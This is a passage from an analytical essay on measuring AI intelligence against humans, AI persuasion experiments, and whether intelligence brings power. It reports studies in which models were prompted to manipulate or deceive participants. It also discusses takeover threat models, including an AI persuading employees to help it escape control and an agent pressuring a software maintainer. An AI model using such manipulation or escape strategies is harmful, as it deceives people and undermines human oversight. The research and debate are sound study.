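So humans can be placed on a technical version of the index, but not yet on a general one. The lab estimates that the best models passed its specialists in 2025, but says that this applies to well-defined technical questions and doesn't mean AI can do a specialist's job. Restricting the index to technical questions also favours AI, because people did very well on the eight missing benchmarks. The lab has since fitted a version with four scales. On it, the best models are probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, but specialists still lead on abstract puzzles. This version describes people better, but it gives a profile of abilities, which again raises the question of how to weight the parts.

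### IQ tests for models

An IQ score shows where a person ranks within a human population, but newspapers sometimes also convert an AI model's test results into an IQ. Joseph Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that using IQ tests and college entrance exams this way ignores the differences between humans and AI and misleads the public.

The conversion works only if the questions measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Haznitrama and colleagues examined this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists regard as one of the best measures of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last cell missing. People averaged 81% with pictures. Nine people who tried versions made of letters and symbols averaged 43% with multiple-choice answers and 44% when they had to write their own. Models did better with text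 than with pictures, and the best of them matched or beat the people on text, so a tester can put either side ahead by choosing the format.

The answer format also affected which model scored higher. With eight options to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When the models had to write out the missing item, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. The researchers had switched off Claude's extended reasoning for this test because it used up the model's output limit. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may vary less between formats, but the result is a good reason to ask for answers in more than one format.

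Equal scores can also have different causes, so a person and a model with the same score may need very different kinds of help. In one memory test, players open boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and lose marks for going back to a box they should know is empty. Models got a full record of their earlier moves, because they keep no memory between turns. People who had the same record scored 98%, so their main difficulty had been remembering. Some models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even with the record. GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the testers added a text description that contained no new information.

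*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that human test frameworks don't suit language models at all. Eight models all got full marks on a 50-question test of acquired knowledge, and the paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 10^120. That calculation assumes that the models were guessing, but eight well-read people could also all get full marks on an easy quiz. The result does show that the test was too easy to rank the models or measure how far above the pass mark they were. The paper also claims that any *g* factor in language models comes from their training data, their design and the way testers word and encode the questions, and so has nothing in common with human *g*. It calls this a theorem, but lists possible causes without showing that they are the only ones. Researchers have checked that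 IQ scores predict things like job performance in people, and the safer conclusion is that nobody can assume the same prediction holds for a model.

### How much uncertainty to report

Repeating a test is the simplest check. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 41% over three identical runs of the easier picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 38 points, so a single run could have made it look either very good or very bad. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is often unclear whether a higher rank reflects a better model or a quirk of the evaluation. They used results from more than 4,000 models to separate the sources of that noise.

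Ho and colleagues draw their error bars by moving one model's capability until the overall fit gets 5% worse. This shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses the same method for its human groups and calls the result a 95% confidence interval, although a 5% worse fit isn't the same as a 5% chance of being wrong.

The lab forecast that AI would match the top human performers on its single technical scale around October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. The lab says this range leaves out uncertainty about how good those performers are. Its table of human scores includes only two results for them, both 90%, one from the Olympiad medallist and the other from the top player on GeoBench. One or two more scores from other outstanding people could move the date by more than the stated range.

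Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model*. They recommend looking at how success changes with difficulty. This difference matters in any long plan, because most of the steps are easy. A system that fails 1% of easy steps gets through 50 of them without an error only about 61% of the time, so it would have to notice and repair its own mistakes. A system that fails only on the hardest problems could often choose a plan that avoids them.

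## How persuasion and manipulation relate to intelligence

Most versions of the domination claim rely on persuasion at some point, because an AI that can't do something itself may be able to get a person to do it. Persuasion experiments are also relevant to ranking, because they can show whether models with higher general ability persuade better.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them decide. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug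 is persuading rationally. A salesman who falsely says that the drug's price will double tomorrow is manipulating the patient, even if the drug would help.

On this definition, manipulation wrongs people by how it works, whether or not it succeeds. Most experiments measure only how far people's opinions move, so they can't distinguish an AI that reasons well from one that misleads well unless someone also checks the conversations.

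Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure both the methods and the results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read information cards slanted towards one option.

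The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The results also differed across subjects and countries. A model's tendency to manipulate and its success at influencing people therefore need separate tests, and a score from one setting may not apply in another.

### Three explanations of social influence

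In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats social influence as a cognitive skill. He lists social manipulation, which covers persuasion, rhetoric and modelling people's psychology, as one of six "superpowers" that an AI might have. An AI with this ability could recruit human supporters, or persuade the people guarding it to let it out. Bostrom also thinks an AI that was very good at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other superpowers, so on his view persuasion improves with general capability.

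Alternatively, persuasion may be a separate skill, which developers can train much as they train a program to play chess. A modest model could then be much better at persuasion than a model that is brilliant at mathematics.

Another explanation is that influence depends mostly on trust, access and what the audience already wants. A bank clerk will open the vault when the manager asks, but not for a stranger with a brilliant argument. If this explanation is right, extra intelligence adds less to influence than Bostrom supposes.

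All three views could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If persuasion is part of general ability, larger models should persuade better than smaller ones with the same training. If it is a separate skill, special training should let a small model catch up with a large one. If trust and interests matter most, even a very good persuader should struggle with people who have a strong reason to refuse.

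### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted two months. Their work didn't show which features of a model made it persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated that with 76,977 adults in the UK, who talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

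The researchers varied the models' size, prompts and post-training, which is the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. They also built a reward model, a second AI trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, it chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies.

| What changed | Gain in persuasion, in points |
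|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, across all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing power, among models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open Llama models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of companies' own models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
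| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The gain from computing power supports Bostrom's view, since nobody had aimed the extra training at persuasion. But the gain is small, at 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to match the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. For example, Grok 3 was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, although it was probably much larger.

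The reward model is evidence that developers can train persuasion separately. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kobi Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford announcement that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. The gain came from the reward model, which was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a large model was helping to select the small model's words.

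Personalisation mattered less than people had feared. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, gender and political party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how much information it provided. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Prompts that told a model to appeal to the participant's morals, or to listen and ask questions as some canvassers do, were less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

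More information also meant more mistakes. Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition they tested produced about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

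The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying more, and probably don't cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Mistakes a model makes while generating claims quickly aren't obviously attempts to deceive, so calling them manipulation would be a stretch, but they still misinform the listener.

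Information may not work equally well for every model, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two US policy questions about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In a November 2025 experiment, they compared Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect, measured as the change in the share of people taking the model's side, from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude trailed GPT-5 with the plain instruction and led with the information prompt, although the margins of error are wide.

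Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with changed opinions, while citing sources and numbers had none. These are only correlations, and a model may suggest action once somebody already seems convinced. They don't directly contradict the earlier finding, which came from counting claims rather than rating how prominent the evidence was. But they make it unsafe to assume that using more facts is always the best strategy.

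### AI against trained persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some early studies found AI models at least as persuasive as people while others found people more persuasive, and that context explained much of the difference. In an influential study published in May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against either GPT-4 or another person. Some human and AI debaters received basic details about their opponents, such as age, employment and political affiliation (Bailey, *Chatbots Win the Debate*, 2025). With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where one side did better than the other. But its human opponents were ordinary volunteers who earned nothing extra for winning.

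*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with much stronger human opponents. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, none of whom knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, people discussed one of ten UK policies, typically for 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

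| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations each in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

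The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited them back for coaching, and 43 accepted. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. This cut the AI's estimated lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, comparing each group with the AI in the same experiment. The improvement in the debaters' own scores was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

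A further test showed that much of the AI's lead came from the length and speed of its messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

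Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information, but the comparison with the coached debaters suggests that something else matters too. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five claims after coaching. They did as well as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive. The restricted AI also had more turns, 6.4 per conversation compared with 4.7. The models in these experiments were very good at mathematics and programming, but at human speed they were no more persuasive than good debaters.

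The AI's speed should still count in the comparison, because an AI would keep it in the real world, just as a chess program keeps its ability to examine millions of positions. But people would also regain some advantages that the experiment removed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner could prepare long answers in advance or let an AI draft them.

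In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. This is important because donating, unlike changing an opinion in a survey, costs people money, even if only pennies.

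Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. An AI that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people, but it would need to persuade someone only once to get them to send a payment or share a password.

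### Whether persuasion follows general ability

The experiments support part of Bostrom's view. Models that companies built mainly as general assistants now persuade better than people who have trained for years, at least in short text conversations. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones also persuade better. But a general ranking can't reliably predict which model will persuade best. Post-training can matter more than size, as it did with the two versions of GPT-4o. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, even though analysts they cite had just credited Gemini 3 with the largest jump in general performance in more than half a year.

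Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that newer models beat campaign advertisements, while an older one had only matched them in a similar experiment. On the tuition question, the average effect was 20.3 points for the AI and 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. This suggests progress, but the newer models also differ from the older one in their post-training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from capability. Some of the lead over advertisements may also come from the format, since the AI had a seven-turn conversation and the video lasted less than a minute. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

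Nobody has settled whether a more capable model would persuade better if its training and the number of claims it made were fixed. The larger models with identical post-training may have done better partly because they made more claims. Fixing the number of claims would test whether capability helps in other ways, but it would also remove part of capability's effect, since finding twenty relevant facts in a second is itself an ability. A weak model told to produce twenty might fill the list with irrelevant ones.

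A modest model could probably persuade better than most people, and perhaps better than some experts. The small Llama model reached about 9 points with help from the reward model, close to the elite debaters' 8.3. The two figures come from experiments with different policies and control groups, so only a direct comparison could show whether the small model is more persuasive than the debaters. If it is, a test of general ability would miss a system that is dangerous because it persuades so well.

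Persuasion may not be a single ability either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. According to the researchers' later work on expert persuaders, effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. The persuasion score in an ability profile is therefore itself an average of different abilities. A model that is best at changing opinions may not be best at getting people to act, and an AI trying to gain control would need the second ability at least as much.

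### Persuading people against their own interest

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. This is more relevant to the domination claim than opinions about housing policy are, because an AI that wanted control would need people to give up something they value.

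Another essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that evidence has already falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or will soon. The results with debaters and canvassers do make it harder to believe that training protects people's lead in persuasion generally. But they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which compares AI with trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

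The closest test so far is a quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people and paid the 888 quiz takers for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers. Most quiz takers had a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned a bonus for success.

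When their partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 45.7% of the time and human partners 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, compared with 62.4% for those with a deceptive human partner and 55.1% for those with a deceptive Claude. Bad advice from the AI therefore cost people more money than bad advice from a person. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers chose wrong answers because they thought those answers were right, not because they knowingly acted against their own interest.

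People also became more cautious. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. A second experiment with DeepSeek V3 showed a similar decline. Persuasion evidently depends partly on trust, which an AI can lose by repeatedly deceiving the same person.

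| Experiment | Human persuaders | Cost to the person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Policy conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | None |
| Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Professional canvassers | Up to £1, for a charity they might want to help |
| Quiz (Liu and colleagues) | Paid but untrained people | Earnings lost through wrong answers |
| Hidden goals (Akbulut and colleagues) | None; the control group read information cards | Small commitments of money |

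None of these experiments combines trained human rivals with an outcome that people would clearly object to, so the prediction remains untested. A full test would be hard to run because, as Akbulut and colleagues say, researchers can't ethically cause real harm to the people they study. Companies already send their employees fake fraud emails to test their defences, and a similar exercise could compare an AI with professional security testers. It would have to include conversations over several days and requests that employees know they should refuse.

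The comparison also needs to specify whether the humans can use AI. In a separate online summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the prediction compares AI with teams of people working with AI. The debaters had coaching from an AI but couldn't use one during their conversations. If people can use AI too, the result may depend more on whether a human makes the AI more persuasive than on whether AI persuades better than humans.

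### From a survey to the real world

The participants in most of these experiments had agreed to take part for pay, and they stayed in the conversation. David Rand, who co-wrote the 2025 study of what makes models persuasive, points out that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) calls this "a high bar to clear". A campaign message with 37 claims can't persuade someone who deletes it after three words. An AI may also fail to reach people in the first place, because many of the people it would most need to reach use systems that check who is contacting them.

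The stakes were also low. People may move 13 points on a policy they have rarely thought about, but much less on something that matters to them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is still a large shift for six minutes, but choosing a president affects people less directly than handing over their savings.

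In most of the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. Real campaigns face opponents, and people who receive a surprising request can ask a colleague about it. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. The domination claim raises a harder version of this problem, because using one AI to check another's arguments would help people only if the AI doing the checking were on their side.

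Relationships could give either humans or AI an advantage in persuasion. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better. But an AI can also become familiar to someone who talks to it every day. The quiz suggests that people trust an AI less once they catch it deceiving them, but it lasted for only ten questions. It might be much easier for an assistant to mislead someone once after being right for a year.

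Average effects can also be a poor guide to the danger. Swinging an election requires moving many people a little, but an AI trying to escape a company's control might need only one employee to help. If each attempt had an independent one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts would give the AI about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because someone who refuses can report the attempt, which can put everyone else on guard. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a software maintainer, who refused. We can't infer from one refusal how often people would give in, but it illustrates that an agent's persistence can fail against someone who has the authority and a reason to refuse.

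### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, included persuasion as one of four categories in December 2023. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through other means, including its rules for model behaviour and restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covered models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

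OpenAI's approach makes sense if the main danger is a customer running a propaganda campaign, since the company can close the customer's account. It does little about an open model that someone has trained on their own computer to persuade people. It also fits the domination claim less well, because an AI that persuades people for its own purposes isn't a customer breaking the rules. Google DeepMind's threshold at least requires the company to find out what a model can do before releasing it, though its wording also concerns misuse by people.

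Regulators also have to choose whether to define manipulation by its methods or its results. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition, partly because a company can examine a model's behaviour before release, when no harm has yet happened. Their work, which explains the manipulation tests behind Google's published safety results for Gemini 3, also shows why this examination is difficult. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers would be quick and cheap, but the count didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds, so companies will still have to test a model on people to find out how well it manipulates them.

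## Does higher intelligence bring power over others?

People have gained power through persuasion, but also through elections, money, inheritance and force. The domination claim assumes that intelligence helps with enough of these to put a more intelligent AI in control. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that people who discuss AI overestimate how much intelligence helps. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked him whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

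We could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. Stalin would then no longer rank as the most intelligent, and those who replaced him at the top would have little power. Patel says "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects that extreme power correlates more weakly with this kind of intelligence than with height. The claim that intelligence brings power therefore looks false under this definition, although it is trivially true under the first.

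The first definition is easier to defend than Patel suggests. Stalin achieved his goals with an army and a secret police, and a fair test of ability would give everyone the same resources. Legg and Hutter's measure does this by testing every agent in the same environments. Stalin was a cobbler's son, so his rise is some evidence of ability, but it also owed a lot to timing and to his rivals' mistakes. Once we separate ability from resources, the claim that intelligence brings power is no longer true by definition, so it needs evidence.

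Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the US government as legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that software could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers are making AI more intelligent by training it for valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this brings much power.

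One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter too. This answers the point about physicists but not Patel's doubt about coding, since a model might learn to program brilliantly without acquiring those other traits.

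Patel expects intelligence to matter more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, but that a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. The national figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the IQ data are poor for many countries and prosperity itself improves schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, not that a single AI will outthink humanity. People could lose control of the economy that way too, so his disagreement with the domination claim is more about how AI would gain power than about whether it could.

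### Power to act and power over people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. One agent can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. For example, someone who develops a cure for cancer can do more with the money it earns, and the patients can do more with their health.

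The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the first kind. Money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals have a reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that people would have less power. The philosopher Bales points out that anyone who draws that conclusion has switched from one meaning of "power" to the other.

He describes two ways to repair the argument. An AI might want power over people as a means to something else, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Or the way it gains or uses its power to act might leave people with less, for example if it takes land and electricity they need. The comparison with animals includes both, since farmers control cattle directly, while people have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forests.

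The first route works only if the AI's abilities are in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales isn't sure that any system in between would be able to take control and still have a reason to. Even for such a system, force might be a bad strategy, because people would fight back using the AI systems they still controlled and might find allies among other AI systems. Trade could be a better way to get people's labour.

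But trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Bales notes that a system that gained nothing from humans would have one less reason to avoid harming them. The danger would then depend largely on the scope of its goals. An AI that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute gains nothing from running the world, but an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more resources. Bales concludes that the most radical losses of human power would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

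### What Swedish executives and politicians scored

Sweden has unusually good evidence on who gains power, because for decades it tested almost every young man for military service. Recruits took a test of reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed them and scored qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The men were assessed at about 18, before they had run companies or won elections, so their later power can't have caused their scores.

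*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the results of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

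Adams and colleagues then combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who would become a chief executive. The interview score got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. So cognitive ability mattered more than height, at least for running companies, which is some evidence against Patel's suspicion. The median large-company chief executive had a higher combined score than 95% of men. But managers who beat that median score and never ran a large company during those years outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

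Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found a similar pattern in politics. On a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, average scores rose from 5.1 for the population to 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84. Family background explains only part of this, since the gap between councillors and their own siblings was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population.

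Some people with much less power scored higher still, as the averages for 2011 show:

| Men born 1951–1980 | Cognitive score (1–9) | Leadership score from the interview (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

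In Sweden, people who gain power tend to be well above average in reasoning, but they stand out at least as much for qualities that a reasoning test doesn't measure. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against generalizing from one country to the rest of the world, and a stable democracy is a poor guide to how someone like Stalin takes over a state. The results also matter for testing AI. Persistence and calm under pressure help with many kinds of task, so they arguably belong to general intelligence in the broad sense, but a science or mathematics exam would mostly miss them.

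Very high intelligence may make it harder to lead people. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared managers' intelligence with how others rated their leadership. The sample was 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies, according to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The British Psychological Society reports that the association between higher IQ and less effective leadership was statistically significant above an IQ of 128. The most intelligent managers used effective leadership styles less, but were no more likely to use harmful ones, such as leaving staff to fend for themselves.

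The University of Lausanne points out that these ratings mainly reflect what subordinates thought of their managers, not how well the managers performed. John Antonakis expects a very high IQ to be less of a problem in strategic jobs, where results count for more than relationships. One explanation for the pattern is that people find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. That might not hold an AI back much, because models already persuade ordinary people well in conversation, and an AI could do much of its work through copies of itself, which would have no trouble following it.

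### The most powerful person among eight billion

A calculation shows why the most powerful person is unlikely to be the most intelligent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that intelligence and power both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.3. Among eight billion people, the most powerful would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in power. That person's expected intelligence would be 0.3 × 6.3, or about 1.9 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 128. About 230 million people would be more intelligent than that.

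The prediction for any one person is also very uncertain. With a correlation of 0.3, intelligence accounts for only 9% of the variation in power, so there is a 95% chance that the most powerful person's IQ is between 100, the average, and 156.

Intelligence could still be a cause of power. Suppose that, in the example, each extra standard deviation of intelligence raises a person's expected power by 0.3 standard deviations, and luck, family and charisma account for the rest. The most powerful person still has an expected IQ of 128. Physicists would therefore probably not be running the world even if intelligence helped people gain power.

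The calculation also doesn't help predict what an AI far above the human range could do, because the correlation describes people, who each have one body and one lifetime, think at roughly similar speeds and can own property. The same formula implies that an AI would have to be 21 standard deviations above the average human, with an IQ of 415, before we should expect it to match the most powerful person alive, and that figure isn't credible for the same reason. Beyond the human range, extra intelligence might add very little power, as the managers' ratings suggest, or it might add a great deal, for instance by letting an AI invent a weapon that nobody else has.

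Defenders of the domination claim sometimes reply that humans are so similar in intelligence that comparing them can't show how much it matters. Katja Grace disputes this in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, with the example of chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which gives the best player expected odds of about 100,000 to one. Chess programs took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

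Chess shows that human abilities can differ enormously. But the difference in skill decides almost everything in chess because both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good amateur. The contests that matter for the domination claim are more like this uneven game, because people would start with the money, the armies and the legal rights. Grace similarly says she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually overcome every disadvantage in money, allies and trust.

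### Toddlers, apes and inherited knowledge

Comparisons among people can't settle what happens beyond the human range. Comparisons with other species may tell us more, but they depend on the human case, because most animals don't control less intelligent ones. Grace points out, for example, that elephants don't rule gnats. Researchers also disagree about how much of human success comes from the intelligence of individuals.

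A 2007 study in *Science* by Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on physical and social tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and working out what a person was looking at. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%.

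In the study, young children were no better than chimpanzees at solving physical problems, but they were much better at learning from others. One weakness is that the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Another is that toddlers' brains are still growing. Adults easily outperform chimpanzees on physical problems, but they have had years of teaching, so their lead doesn't show whether the brain or the teaching matters more.

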